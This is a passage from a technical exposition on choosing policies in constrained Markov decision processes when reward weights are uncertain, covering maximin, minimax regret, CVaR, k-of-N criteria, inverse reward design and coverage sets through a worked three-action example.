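$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & \delta\\ \text{subject to}\quad & V(w^j)-\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\;w^j\cdot r(s,a)\ \le\ \delta\quad\text{for each corner } j,\\ & \text{the flow equations},\quad \mu(s,a)\ge 0,\\ & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c_k(s,a)\le b_k\quad\text{for each cost } k.\end{aligned}$$

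If every weighting of the $m$ objectives is possible, the corners are the $m$ weightings that put everything on one objective. The planner first solves $m$ single-objective problems, each under all the budgets, to find the best feasible return $J_i^*$ on each objective alone. It then solves one more linear program, with $m$ regret constraints, to minimise the largest gap $J_i^*-J_i(\pi)$. It never needs a list of policies. For 20 states, 4 actions and 5 objectives, this takes six linear programs with about 80 unknowns each.

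The last program has the same form as the maximin program, except that it subtracts $V(w^j)$ from the return at each corner. If every weighting is possible, minimising regret is equivalent to subtracting from each measure its best feasible value and then maximising the worst-case return. If those best values are all equal, the two criteria choose the same policies.

### The solution of the three-action example

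Within the budget, the first measure can reach at most 1.8, at the corner (1.8, 0.6), and the second at most 3, at the corner (0, 3). The planner minimises the larger of the two regrets, $1.8-J_1$ and $3-J_2$. Setting them equal gives the line $J_2=J_1+1.2$, which meets the edge $J_1+J_2=3$ of the feasible region at (0.9, 2.1). The minimax-regret policy therefore plays $a_1$ with probability 0.3 and $a_2$ with probability 0.7, and its maximum regret is 0.9.

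No policy does better. The average of the two regrets is $2.4-(J_1+J_2)/2$, and no action's two rewards add up to more than 3, so the average is at least 0.9. The larger regret is at least the average, so it is also at least 0.9.

| $w_1$ | Best feasible return | Return of maximin policy | Regret of maximin policy | Return of minimax-regret policy | Regret of minimax-regret policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
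| 0 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The maximin policy has a maximum regret of 1.6, at the weights (0, 1). The minimax-regret policy has a maximum regret of 0.9, but its worst-case return is also 0.9, compared with 1.4 for the maximin policy. The minimax-regret policy has the higher return when $w_1$ is below 7/12 and the lower return when it is above.

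The two policies differ because of the budget. Without it, the best value on each measure is 3, and both criteria choose the even mixture of $a_1$ and $a_2$. Under the budget, the maximin policy uses its whole allowance of $a_1$ to raise the return on the first measure. The minimax-regret policy gives a lower return on that measure, because the highest return possible there within the budget is only 1.8.

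The minimax-regret policy also leaves part of the budget unused, with an average cost of 0.3 against a cap of 0.4. Raising the cap to 0.41 still increases the best value on the first measure to 1.82 and the minimax regret to 0.91. A looser budget can never lower the best worst-case return, but it can increase regret because it also helps the informed planner with which the policy is compared.

Mixing lowers the maximum regret, just as it improved the worst-case return. The only deterministic policies within the budget are choosing $a_2$ forever, which has a maximum regret of 1.8, and choosing $a_3$ forever, which has a maximum regret of 2. Even the better one has twice the maximum regret of the mixture.

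The order of play also matters for regret, although it did not for the worst-case return. An agent who hears the weights first can play the best policy for them and have no regret, while an agent who must commit first risks a regret of 0.9. Regret is convex in the weights rather than linear, so the averaging behind the minimax theorem does not work for a single weighting. The equality returns if the opponent can choose the weights at random and hide the result until the agent commits. Choosing (1, 0) or (0, 1) by a fair coin gives every policy an expected regret of at least 0.9, by the averaging argument above. If the opponent instead announced the average weighting (1/2, 1/2), the minimax-regret policy would have no regret.

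### When there are too many corners

Xu and Mannor prove that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard in general. The small linear program is consistent with this result because it takes the corners of the set of possible rewards as input. A set described by linear inequalities, as in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012), can have exponentially many corners.

Suppose the reward for each state-action pair can be anything between $-1$ and 1, independently of the others. Against a given competitor, the worst reward is 1 wherever the competitor goes more often than $\pi$ and $-1$ wherever it goes less often. The pairwise regret is then

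$$\sum_{s,a}\big|\mu'(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big|,$$

and finding the maximum regret of $\pi$ means finding the policy whose frequencies differ most from those of $\pi$ in total. Fixing which differences are positive and which are negative turns this into an ordinary MDP. But with 10 states and 5 actions there are $2^{50}$ such patterns of signs, one for each corner of the reward set.

The maximin problem on the same reward set stays easy to solve because its inner problem minimises a linear function and can be replaced using linear-programming duality. The inner problem for regret maximises a convex function, which can have several local maxima. In the example, the maximin policy's regret has two local maxima, 1.6 at $w_1=0$ and 0.4 at $w_1=1$, and falls to zero between them at $w_1=2/3$. An uphill search from $w_1=0.9$ therefore stops at a regret of 0.4 and misses the maximum of 1.6.

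Duality does work against one competitor at a time. Regan and Boutilier describe a linear program by Xu and Mannor that adds a block of dual variables for every policy that is optimal for some possible reward, which is practical when there are few such policies. With only a few measures, a designer can also usually list the corners of the set of possible weights. If $m$ weights sum to 1 and satisfy $n$ inequalities, at least $m-1$ of the inequalities hold with equality at each corner, so there are at most $\binom{n}{m-1}$ corners. Four measures and 20 inequalities give at most 1,140, and solving that many small linear programs is routine. The hardness result therefore matters mainly when many separate rewards are uncertain.

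Restricting the planner to deterministic policies makes the problem hard even with a short list of candidate MDPs. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a finite list, finding even one deterministic memoryless policy with the least maximum regret is NP-hard. They do this by building a problem in which a zero-regret policy exists exactly when a given logical formula has a solution. Their candidates may differ in transition probabilities as well as rewards. When only the weights differ and the planner may mix policies, the small linear program solves the finite-list case.

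Rigter and colleagues used dynamic programming to minimise worst-case regret. For a known model, they write a policy's regret as a sum of local losses. Each loss is the value lost by taking the policy's action and then acting optimally, rather than acting optimally from the start. They then let an opponent choose the worst model at each step, and claimed that the result was exact when the uncertainty at each state-action pair was independent of the rest. Rigter withdrew this claim in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), and the original paper now has a corrigendum. The problem is that each local loss depends on the optimal value from the next state, which depends on the model everywhere else. If the opponent switches models between steps, the optimal values used to measure the losses change too.

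*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising regret is NP-hard when uncertainty about transitions is independent, although dynamic programming can maximise the worst-case return in the same setting. The stepwise method can still be used as an approximation. Rigter and colleagues let the opponent switch models only every $n$ steps, which weakens the opponent and brings the approximation closer to the true problem. On 250 simulated medical-treatment problems, increasing $n$ from 1 to 3 lowered the average maximum regret from 0.60 to 0.50, on a scale where the worst method on each problem scores 1. The average computing time rose from 5 to 78 seconds.

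### Generating corners as they are needed

Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation to avoid listing all the corners, much as for maximin. The master problem is the small linear program with only the regret constraints found so far. The subproblem searches the whole weight set for the weights at which the master problem's policy has the most regret.

Each round gives a lower and an upper bound on the minimax regret. The master problem leaves out constraints, so its $\delta$ is at most the minimax regret. The subproblem gives the maximum regret of a particular policy, which is at least the minimax regret. In the three-action example, a planner who starts with only the weights (0, 1) gets the policy "always play $a_2$" and $\delta=0$. The subproblem finds a regret of 1.8 at (1, 0). Adding that constraint gives the mixture of 0.3 and 0.7 with $\delta=0.9$. The subproblem then finds no regret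 above 0.9, so the method stops.

The master problem is cheap, and nearly all the work lies in the subproblem. Multiplying unknown weights by unknown frequencies would make it a non-convex quadratic program. Regan and Boutilier instead use a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Written for reward weights and a fixed policy $\pi$, it is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & (1-\gamma)\sum_s\rho(s)\,v(s)-w\cdot J(\pi)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & q(s,a)=w\cdot r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),\\ & v(s)\le q(s,a)+M\,(1-I(s,a)),\\ & \sum_a I(s,a)=1,\quad I(s,a)\in\{0,1\},\quad w\in W.\end{aligned}$$

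The variable $I(s,a)$ is 1 if the competitor takes action $a$ in state $s$. For that action, the second constraint keeps $v(s)$ at or below the action's value $q(s,a)$. For the other actions, the large constant $M$ makes the constraint non-binding. The program therefore optimises over the weights and a deterministic competitor together.

This formulation assumes there are no budgets, so that some deterministic policy is optimal for any given weights. With a budget, the best feasible policy may have to mix deterministic policies, in which case the program would underestimate regret. In the example, the best deterministic policy within the budget earns 1 at the weights (1, 0), while a mixture earns 1.8. A planner with budgets can still list the corners, because the constrained linear program gives the correct benchmark at each one.

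Regan and Boutilier tested the method on random MDPs with 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, with a separate interval for every state-action reward. On 20 problems with 10 states, the gap between the two bounds shrank quickly in the first rounds, so stopping early still gives a fairly good policy and a bound on how far it is from the best. The time to reach the exact answer grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and they judged the exact method feasible only for small MDPs.

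They therefore also tried dropping the requirement that $I(s,a)$ be a whole number, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The relaxed value function is unreliable because it can include part of the constant $M$. But the weights found with it are still possible, so the planner can solve the MDP at those weights and use the true optimal value. Over 100 runs for each problem size, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%, and the error in a policy's maximum regret did not grow with the number of states. On a problem of sharing computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions, each solution took less than 3 seconds. However, the relaxed subproblem can miss the worst weights, so when it finds no violation, the policy's true maximum regret may still be higher than $\delta$.

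In their later paper, Regan and Boutilier compared run times on very small problems, with 3 to 7 states. Xu and Mannor's linear program took more than 100 seconds when more than 1,000 policies were each optimal for some reward. Replacing the mixed-integer subproblem with one small linear program per such policy made constraint generation roughly ten times faster, not counting the time to find those policies.

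### Shifts, units and added options

Unlike the worst-case return, regret does not depend on the zero point of each measure or on any other addition to the reward that affects all policies equally. Designers sometimes speed up learning by adding one such term, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a score to each state. Over a whole run, the discounted terms cancel in pairs and leave only the score of the starting state, which no policy can influence.

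The units of each measure still matter. If a change of units doubles the first measure, its best value becomes 3.6, and the planner balances $3.6-2J_1$ against $3-J_2$. In the original units, the solution moves from (0.9, 2.1) to (1.2, 1.8), and the agent plays $a_1$ with probability 0.4 instead of 0.3. The length of each weight vector matters for the same reason. Doubling a weight vector does not change which policy is best for it, but it doubles every regret under it and so gives it more influence on the compromise. As with maximin, the designer can undo a change of units by rescaling the weights to match.

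A planner could divide each regret by the best feasible return at the same weights. In the example, this gives probabilities of 0.375 and 0.625, and the policy earns at least 62.5% of the best return at every weighting. Changing the units of the first measure no longer matters. But adding a constant to a measure changes the percentages, so the choice of zero point matters again.

Adding an option can also reverse the ranking of two policies that do not use it. Suppose the agent gains a fourth action that costs nothing and gives the reward pair (2, −2). The best feasible return on the first measure rises from 1.8 to 2.4. Compare two mixtures of $a_1$ and $a_2$:

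| Probability of $a_1$ | Return vector | Maximum regret before | Maximum regret after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.9, 2.1) | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | (1.2, 1.8) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The change switches the minimax-regret policy from the first mixture to the second, even though the second never takes the new action. The maximin policy stays the same because the new action is worth too little at the worst weighting to help. Many decision theorists require that a choice between two options not depend on a third that nobody takes, and minimax regret violates this requirement.

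A defender of the criterion can answer that the violation is intended. Regret compares a policy with what was attainable, and the fourth action shows that more of the first measure was attainable than the planner had thought. A return of 0.9 is then a worse result for someone who cares only about that measure. This answer is convincing if the designer would really use the new action under some possible weights. It is weaker if the action is in the model only because nobody removed it, since the designer must then accept a different policy because of an action that no one intends to allow. Designers should therefore use constraints to exclude unacceptable behaviour before minimising regret, so that it does not set the benchmark.

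Regan and Boutilier argue for minimax regret mainly because it is less conservative than maximin, needs no probabilities over the rewards and helps to choose which questions to ask the user. They also compared the two criteria on 20 random MDPs. The experimenters knew the true reward, and the planner asked questions to narrow the range of possible rewards. The minimax-regret policies came much closer to the optimal return than the maximin policies did. They measured regret under the true reward, which did not favour either criterion by definition, since less regret under a fixed reward means more return. But part of the advantage may have come from the questions, because in some comparisons the planner also used each criterion to choose them. Rigter and colleagues recommend minimax regret for fields such as medicine, where regulators examine a policy before anyone uses it and want a limit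 on how far it can fall short of the optimum.

The case for maximin is strongest when the reward's zero point is meaningful. For example, a network operator who has promised every user the same data rate cares about the lowest rate. If no policy could have made a user's slow connection much faster, the regret for that user is small, but the connection is still too slow.

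## Learning about the weights and using probabilities over them

Maximin and minimax regret both take the weight set as given. That set can come from stated bounds, from a user's answers to questions or from watching someone who already does the task well. If an expert with return vector $J_E$ is optimal within the budgets, then $w\cdot J_E\ge w\cdot J$ for every corner $J$ of the feasible return polytope. The weights that satisfy these inequalities again form a polytope. In the three-action example, if the expert always plays $a_2$, then $w_1$ is at most 1/2. If the designer assumes only that the expert comes within 0.3 of the best return, the bound loosens to 0.625.

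### Choosing questions by regret

Regan and Boutilier narrow the set with bound queries, which ask whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least $b$. They put $b$ at the midpoint of the current interval, so either answer halves it. The same question can be posed as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, so the user doesn't have to think in numbers.

The harder problem is choosing which reward to ask about. One rule picks the reward with the widest interval. A second rule, called "current solution", multiplies each interval's width by how often the minimax-regret policy or its strongest competitor visits that reward's state-action pair, whichever is higher, and picks the reward with the largest product. If neither policy ever collects a reward, learning its value cannot change the regret between them.

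They tested both rules on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. With the second rule, the maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, about two per reward. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions mostly confirmed this. At the end, the intervals had 67.8% of their original total length. Asking about the widest interval cut this to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. On the server problem, with 900 state-action pairs, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which were about 12% of the pairs. Questions chosen from the maximin solution covered 68% of the pairs and left more regret.

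The three-action example shows why so much uncertainty can remain. With no information, the minimax regret is 0.9. Suppose the designer asks whether $w_1$ is at least 1/2. If the answer is no, always playing $a_2$ is optimal at every remaining weighting, so further questions are useless even though half the range is left. If the answer is yes, the minimax regret is 0.2, and another question may be worthwhile.

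In these experiments, a simulated user answered every question correctly. A single wrong answer from a real user could exclude the true reward, and the method would then report zero regret for a policy that is not optimal. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

### When many rewards fit the data

More data of the same kind may not help. The expert who always plays $a_2$ would do so at every $w_1$ below 1/2, so the designer learns nothing new by watching for longer. This is called partial identifiability, which means that several rewards are equally compatible with everything the designer has observed.

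The ambiguity matters only if the agent will face different choices from the expert, since otherwise it can copy the expert with no regret. Suppose the agent also gets a new, costless action with the reward pair (2, 2), which is better than $a_2$ when $w_1$ is above 1/3. If the designer picks $w_1=0$ from the compatible range, the agent will always play $a_2$, with a regret of 0.5 if the true weight is 1/2. If the designer picks $w_1=1/2$, the agent will always play the new action, with a regret of 1 if the true weight is 0. Playing the new action a third of the time and $a_2$ otherwise limits the regret to 1/3.

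Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most reward-learning methods do pick an arbitrary compatible reward and then treat it as the truth. They propose choosing

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards compatible with all the feedback, $x$ is whatever the designer has to choose, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. For planning under a budget, they define the loss as the regret against the best policy within that budget, so $x$ is the minimax-regret policy. They call the resulting worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. If it is too high, the designer needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee.

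Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy is than another. In a small driving example with six pieces of feedback, the difference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02 across the rewards compatible with that feedback. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82; the true difference was 0.39. Choosing an arbitrary compatible reward could have given an error as large as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not determine which policy was better.

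### Planning for the mean weights

A designer may also know how likely each weighting is. Suppose the agent maximises expected return under a probability distribution over $w$ and learns nothing more about the weights while it acts. Its return vector does not depend on $w$, so

$$\mathbb E\big[w\cdot J(\pi)\big]=\mathbb E[w]\cdot J(\pi).$$

The agent should therefore act as if the weights were known to equal their mean. The planner solves one ordinary constrained linear program, and the spread of the distribution does not affect the solution. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses this result to plan with a distribution over rewards. Minimising expected regret gives the same policy, because the expected value of $V(w)$ does not depend on what the agent does.

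The result requires known transition probabilities. If they are uncertain, a policy that is optimal for the average model can do badly on average across the possible models. The length of each weight vector also matters. If one user's weights are (1, 0), another's are (0, 1), and both are equally likely, the mean is (1/2, 1/2). Replacing (1, 0) with (2, 0) leaves the first user's ranking of policies unchanged but changes the mean to (1, 1/2), which puts twice as much weight on the first reward as on the second. So besides assigning probabilities to users' preferences, the designer must also decide how much a unit of one user's return counts relative to a unit of another's.

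If the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely, the best expected return within the budget is 1.5. The agent can achieve this by always playing $a_2$, which earns either 3 or 0, or by choosing the corner (1.2, 1.8), which earns at least 1.2, so expected return does not distinguish between the two.

### The value of learning the weights first

An agent that learns the weights before acting earns $V(w)$ for whichever weighting is true. The expected gain is

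$$\mathbb E[V(w)]-V(\mathbb E[w]).$$

The value of learning the weights cannot be negative, because $V$ is convex. In the example, the informed agent earns a return of 1.8 under (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1), an average of 2.4. Learning the weights therefore raises expected return from 1.5 to 2.4, and the designer should give up at most 0.9 in return for the information. If the weight set is convex, knowing the weights in advance does not improve the worst-case return.

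Unreliable information has some value too. If a user's answer identifies the true weighting 80% of the time, the agent's mean weights become (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8). The best returns for these weights are 1.56 and 2.4, which average 1.98, so the answer is worth 0.48. An answer that cannot change the policy is worth nothing, however much it narrows the distribution. *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (Delage and Mannor, 2007) considers a similar problem, in which the planner can spend money, time or computation to reduce its uncertainty.

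### Between the mean and the worst case

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study criteria that trade off optimism against pessimism. Percentile optimisation looks for the highest return that a policy reaches with a chosen probability $\eta$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(w\cdot J(\pi)\ge y\big)\ge\eta.$$

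This is NP-hard in general, even with known transitions. Mannor (2007), in *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, gives a tractable case, in which the rewards follow a normal distribution. If the weights have mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a policy's return is also normal, and the objective becomes

$$m\cdot J-z_\eta\sqrt{J^\top\Sigma J},$$

with $z_\eta$ about 1.64 for $\eta=0.95$. The planner subtracts a penalty for spread from the mean return, and for $\eta$ of at least 1/2 this is a convex problem that standard solvers handle.

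The percentile criterion does not account for how bad the remaining cases are. In the example with two equally likely weightings and $\eta=0.5$, the best policy is to play $a_2$ forever, because it earns 3 under one weighting, even though it earns nothing under the other. If $\eta$ is slightly above 0.5, the policy must do well under both weightings, so the best policy becomes the maximin policy, which guarantees 1.4.

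Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, instead averages the return over the worst fraction $1-\alpha$ of cases. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximise it with a linear program over occupancy measures. For sampled weightings $w^i$ with probabilities $p_i$, and with budgets added, it is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\\ \text{subject to}\quad & z_i\ge\sigma-w^i\cdot J,\quad z_i\ge0,\\ & \text{the flow equations},\ \mu\ge0\ \text{and the budgets}.\end{aligned}$$

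Here $\sigma$ is the cut-off for the worst cases, and $z_i$ is the amount by which the return under $w^i$ falls short of it.

For linear rewards, maximising CVaR is the same as maximin over a smaller weight set. By linear-programming duality, CVaR is the lowest expected return an opponent can cause by changing the probabilities, if the opponent may raise each $p_i$ to at most $p_i/(1-\alpha)$. The smaller set consists of the weighted averages of the $w^i$ that the opponent can produce under this limit. It contains only the mean at $\alpha=0$ and grows to include every weighted average as $\alpha$ approaches 1. In the example, $\alpha=0.2$ lets $w_1$ range from 0.375 to 0.625, and the planner picks the corner (1.2, 1.8), for a CVaR of 1.425. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/4, the range includes 2/3 and the maximin policy is best.

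Brown and colleagues also blend CVaR with the mean return. They tested this on a machine that ages through four states, where the cost of skipping a repair is usually low but occasionally very high. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and $\alpha=0.99$, the policy optimised for mean return never repaired the machine. The policy optimised for CVaR alone sometimes repaired it in the second and third states and always in the fourth. Blの policies had slightly lower expected return but much better tail outcomes. In a second test, with one ambiguous demonstration, their policies beat a worst-case method and a risk-neutral one on both mean return and CVaR. However, they measured both under the same distribution that their method optimised over, so the test does not measure how the policies perform when that distribution is wrong.

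Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, propose the k-of-N criterion, which requires only the ability to sample reward functions. It draws $N$ of them, evaluates the policy under each and averages the $k$ lowest returns. The policy's score is the expected value of that average. If $k=N$, the score is the ordinary expected return. If $k=1$ and $N$ is large, it is close to the worst case, and with a fixed ratio $k/N$ it approaches CVaR as $N$ grows. Criteria with the same ratio can still produce different policies. In a simulated diabetes problem, where the transitions were also uncertain, 10-of-50 did worse than 1-of-5 in the good cases and slightly better in the worst fifth.

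They compute a policy by treating the criterion as a game in which an opponent picks the $k$ worst of each set of $N$ draws. The agent repeatedly adjusts its action probabilities towards actions that would have done better against those picks. When only rewards are uncertain, this takes time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. They also prove that a much wider class of criteria is tractable, provided worse percentiles never get less weight than better ones. Percentile optimisation fails this condition because it puts all its weight on one percentile and none on worse ones.

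### Where the probabilities come from

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) derives a distribution from the reward that a designer wrote down. It treats that reward, the proxy, as evidence about what the designer wanted, and assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the expected feature totals when an agent follows the proxy in that environment. The probability of true weights $w$ given the proxy weights $\tilde w$ is then

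$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $\beta$ measures how skilled the designer is assumed to be, and $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each possible proxy, so the paper approximates it.

If the training environment contains no lava, no proxy can lead the agent into lava there, so the weight on lava has no effect on the likelihood. A prior that treats the features independently then leaves that weight as uncertain as before. A robot that takes the proxy literally drives through lava, while the paper's worst-case planner avoids it because some of the inferred weights on lava are very negative. The planning step is essential, because a planner that uses the mean weights treats lava as neutral if the prior for lava is centred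 on zero. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* adapts the same inference to several proxies, one per environment, but plans with the mean.

Later work replaces the explicit inference with a group of neural networks. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The networks started from different random values and saw the data in different orders, so they agreed on familiar images and often disagreed on new ones. An agent earned 1 for naming the digit correctly, 0 for a mistake, and 0.25 whenever it asked for help. The researchers then computed k-of-N policies for images of clothing and letters, which the networks had never seen.

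When the opponent chose the worst networks separately for each image, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, while policies that relied on a single network asked on about 2% and 1%. When the opponent had to choose networks that were bad on average across all the images, the 1-of-20 figures fell to 29% and 6%. On familiar digits, every policy was at least 96.9% accurate, and even the most cautious asked for help less than 2% of the time.

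The agent was not told that asking for help was safe. It avoided risk because all the networks had learned that the reward for asking was constant. In another version, help was available only for some images, and asking for it on the others was heavily penalised. The cautious policies asked only when help was available. But with noisy rewards and 1% of the training images, choosing a smaller $k$ did not make the agent more cautious, because the networks had not learned that asking for help gave a steady reward. With 10% of the images, a smaller $k$ again made the agent more cautious.

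The team also trained networks on a driving task where obstacles appeared only beside the road, then put obstacles on the road. Cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the others nearly always drove at full speed. All these tasks are small, and the method evaluates every policy exactly in an environment with known transitions. The new situations also had no official reward, so the researchers judged caution from the policies' behaviour.

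### Priors and the edge of the set

Supporters of worst-case methods argue that designers often have no credible probabilities for the weights. Lazzati and Metelli choose the minimax rule for this reason. Regan and Boutilier add that minimax-regret decisions are often easier to compute than ones that maximise expected value. That isn't true here, because maximising expected value only requires solving one ordinary linear program with the mean weights.

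Brown and colleagues, as well as Chen and Bowling, object that worst-case methods ignore how likely each case is. In the three-action example, suppose $w_1$ has a 99% chance of being between 0 and 1/2, with every value in that range equally likely, and a 1% chance of being 1. The minimax-regret policy for the range from 0 to 1/2 always plays $a_2$. Adding $w_1 = 1$ to the set moves the policy to (0.9, 2.1), which lowers expected return from 2.23 to 1.79. A designer might accept that loss to guard against a catastrophic case, but would first want to know that its probability was only 1%.

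A wrong prior can do just as much harm. If the designer assigns 80% probability to (1, 0) and 20% to (0, 1), planning for the mean leads to the corner (1.8, 0.6). If (0, 1) is true, the agent earns 0.6, while the maximin policy would have earned 1.4 and the minimax-regret policy 2.1. CVaR and k-of-N reduce this risk only if the prior gives the true weighting enough probability to appear among the bad cases. These criteria depend most on the tail of the distribution, where designers usually have the least data.

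The lava example shows that the Bayesian and worst-case approaches are similar when data are lacking. A Bayesian robot avoids lava because its prior includes very negative weights for lava, and a worst-case robot avoids it because its weight set does. In both cases the designer had to include those weights. A probabilistic method is more useful when the designer has evidence about frequencies, such as records of many users' preferences. Without such evidence, a worst-case method at least makes the assumption easy to inspect, because the designer can look at the worst weighting and judge whether it is plausible. If it is not, asking a question that rules it out may help more than changing the criterion.

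## Whether a finite set of policies covers every weighting

A planner who will learn the weights before acting needs an optimal policy ready for every possible weighting. There are infinitely many weightings, but in a finite MDP without cost budgets, a finite list of deterministic policies contains an optimal one for each. The list can be too long to compute, and some problems outside this setting have no such list.

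### Coverage set, undominated set and Pareto front

A set $C$ of policies is a coverage set for the weight set $W$ if

$$\max_{\pi\in C}\ w\cdot J(\pi)=V(w)\quad\text{for every } w\in W,$$

where $V(w)$ is again the best return at those weights. Roijers and colleagues also require each member to be optimal for at least one weighting, which keeps useless policies off the list.

The undominated set contains every policy that is optimal for at least one weighting. It is always a coverage set, but usually far larger than necessary. In the three-action example without its budget, $a_1$ and $a_2$ tie at the weights (1/2, 1/2), so every mixture of them is optimal there. The undominated set is therefore infinite, even though $a_1$ and $a_2$ alone form a coverage set. Hayes and colleagues note that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, which makes little difference with deterministic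 policies but matters once the agent can randomise.

The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. This definition does not depend on the weights, so learning about them does not shrink the front. If the designer knows that $w_1$ is at most 0.4, the policy that always plays $a_2$ is a complete coverage set by itself, but the front still runs from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The front can also contain policies that are not optimal at any weighting. Among the three deterministic policies, $a_3$ is on the front because neither (3, 0) nor (0, 3) is at least as good as (1, 1) on both measures. But $a_3$ is worth 1 at every weighting, and the better of the other two is always worth at least 1.5.

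### Why a finite coverage set exists

Fix a weighting $w$. The weighted sum $w\cdot r(s,a)$ is then an ordinary single reward, and an MDP with a single reward has a deterministic optimal policy. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions there are only $N=|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, so

$$V(w)=\max_{i=1,\dots,N}\ w\cdot J(\pi^i)$$

for every $w$, and these $N$ policies form a coverage set. Roijers and colleagues give this argument and add that policies with randomisation or memory cannot improve on the list.

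$V$ is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, so it divides the weight set into flat-sided regions, with one return vector best throughout each region. A minimal coverage set has one policy per region. It omits policies that are optimal only on a boundary, where they tie with the policies for the neighbouring regions. For instance, a fourth action with the reward pair (1.5, 1.5) in the three-action example would be optimal at (1/2, 1/2) but unnecessary.

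A small linear program tests whether a policy $\pi$ on the list is redundant:

$$\text{maximise } \delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta\le w\cdot\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi')\big)\ \text{ for every other } \pi' \text{ on the list},\quad w\in W.$$

If the largest $\delta$ is zero or negative, then at every weighting some other policy does at least as well as $\pi$, and the planner can drop $\pi$. The planner has to test policies one at a time so that two identical policies do not eliminate each other.

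Roijers and colleagues warn that whether a policy belongs on the list can depend on where the agent starts. The full list of deterministic policies covers every starting distribution, but a list pruned for one distribution may fail for another. Budgets may also require some of the policies on the list to randomise.

### What a coverage set does not provide

Optimising each objective separately does not produce a coverage set. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, gives an example with one state and three actions whose reward pairs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). The first two actions are each best for one objective. At equal weights, the third action earns 0.6, while the first two and every mixture of them earn 0.5. The third action is optimal whenever $w_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

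The loss can be much larger with more objectives. Suppose there are ten objectives and ten specialist actions, each earning 1 on its own objective and 0 on the rest, plus a compromise action that earns 0.9 on every objective. Solving the ten single-objective problems finds only the specialists. At equal weights, each specialist earns 0.1 and the compromise earns 0.9. Solving the problem at the corners of the weight set was enough for minimax regret, but a coverage set also needs the policies that are best at weights between the corners.

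A member of a coverage set can also be a poor choice if the weights stay unknown. In the three-action example without its budget, the equal mixture of $a_1$ and $a_2$ is optimal under both maximin and minimax regret. The coverage set leaves out $a_3$, yet $a_3$ has a better worst case than $a_1$ or $a_2$ alone. In Wang's example, by contrast, the third action is in the coverage set and is the best single policy under either criterion.

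Mixtures of the members are always good enough, provided $W$ is convex. Let $J$ be the return vector of any policy at all. The minimax theorem gives

$$\max_{\bar J}\ \min_{w\in W}\ w\cdot(\bar J-J)\;=\;\min_{w\in W}\ \max_{\pi\in C}\ w\cdot\big(J(\pi)-J\big)\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $\bar J$ ranges over the return vectors of mixtures of members of $C$. The right side cannot be negative because at each weighting some member earns at least as much as $J$. So there is one mixture that does at least as well as the given policy at every weighting simultaneously. A planner with a coverage set can therefore find a maximin or minimax-regret policy by choosing only the mixing proportions.

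### How long the list gets

Regan and Boutilier counted the policies in their 2010 paper, using random MDPs. They described each state by binary variables and made the reward a sum of terms, each depending on one variable. A term has one unknown value for each setting of its variable, so two terms have four unknown values. The results for 64 states, averaged over 20 MDPs per row, were:

| Unknown reward values | Mean number of policies | Standard deviation | Mean computing time |
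|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.9 | 1 second |
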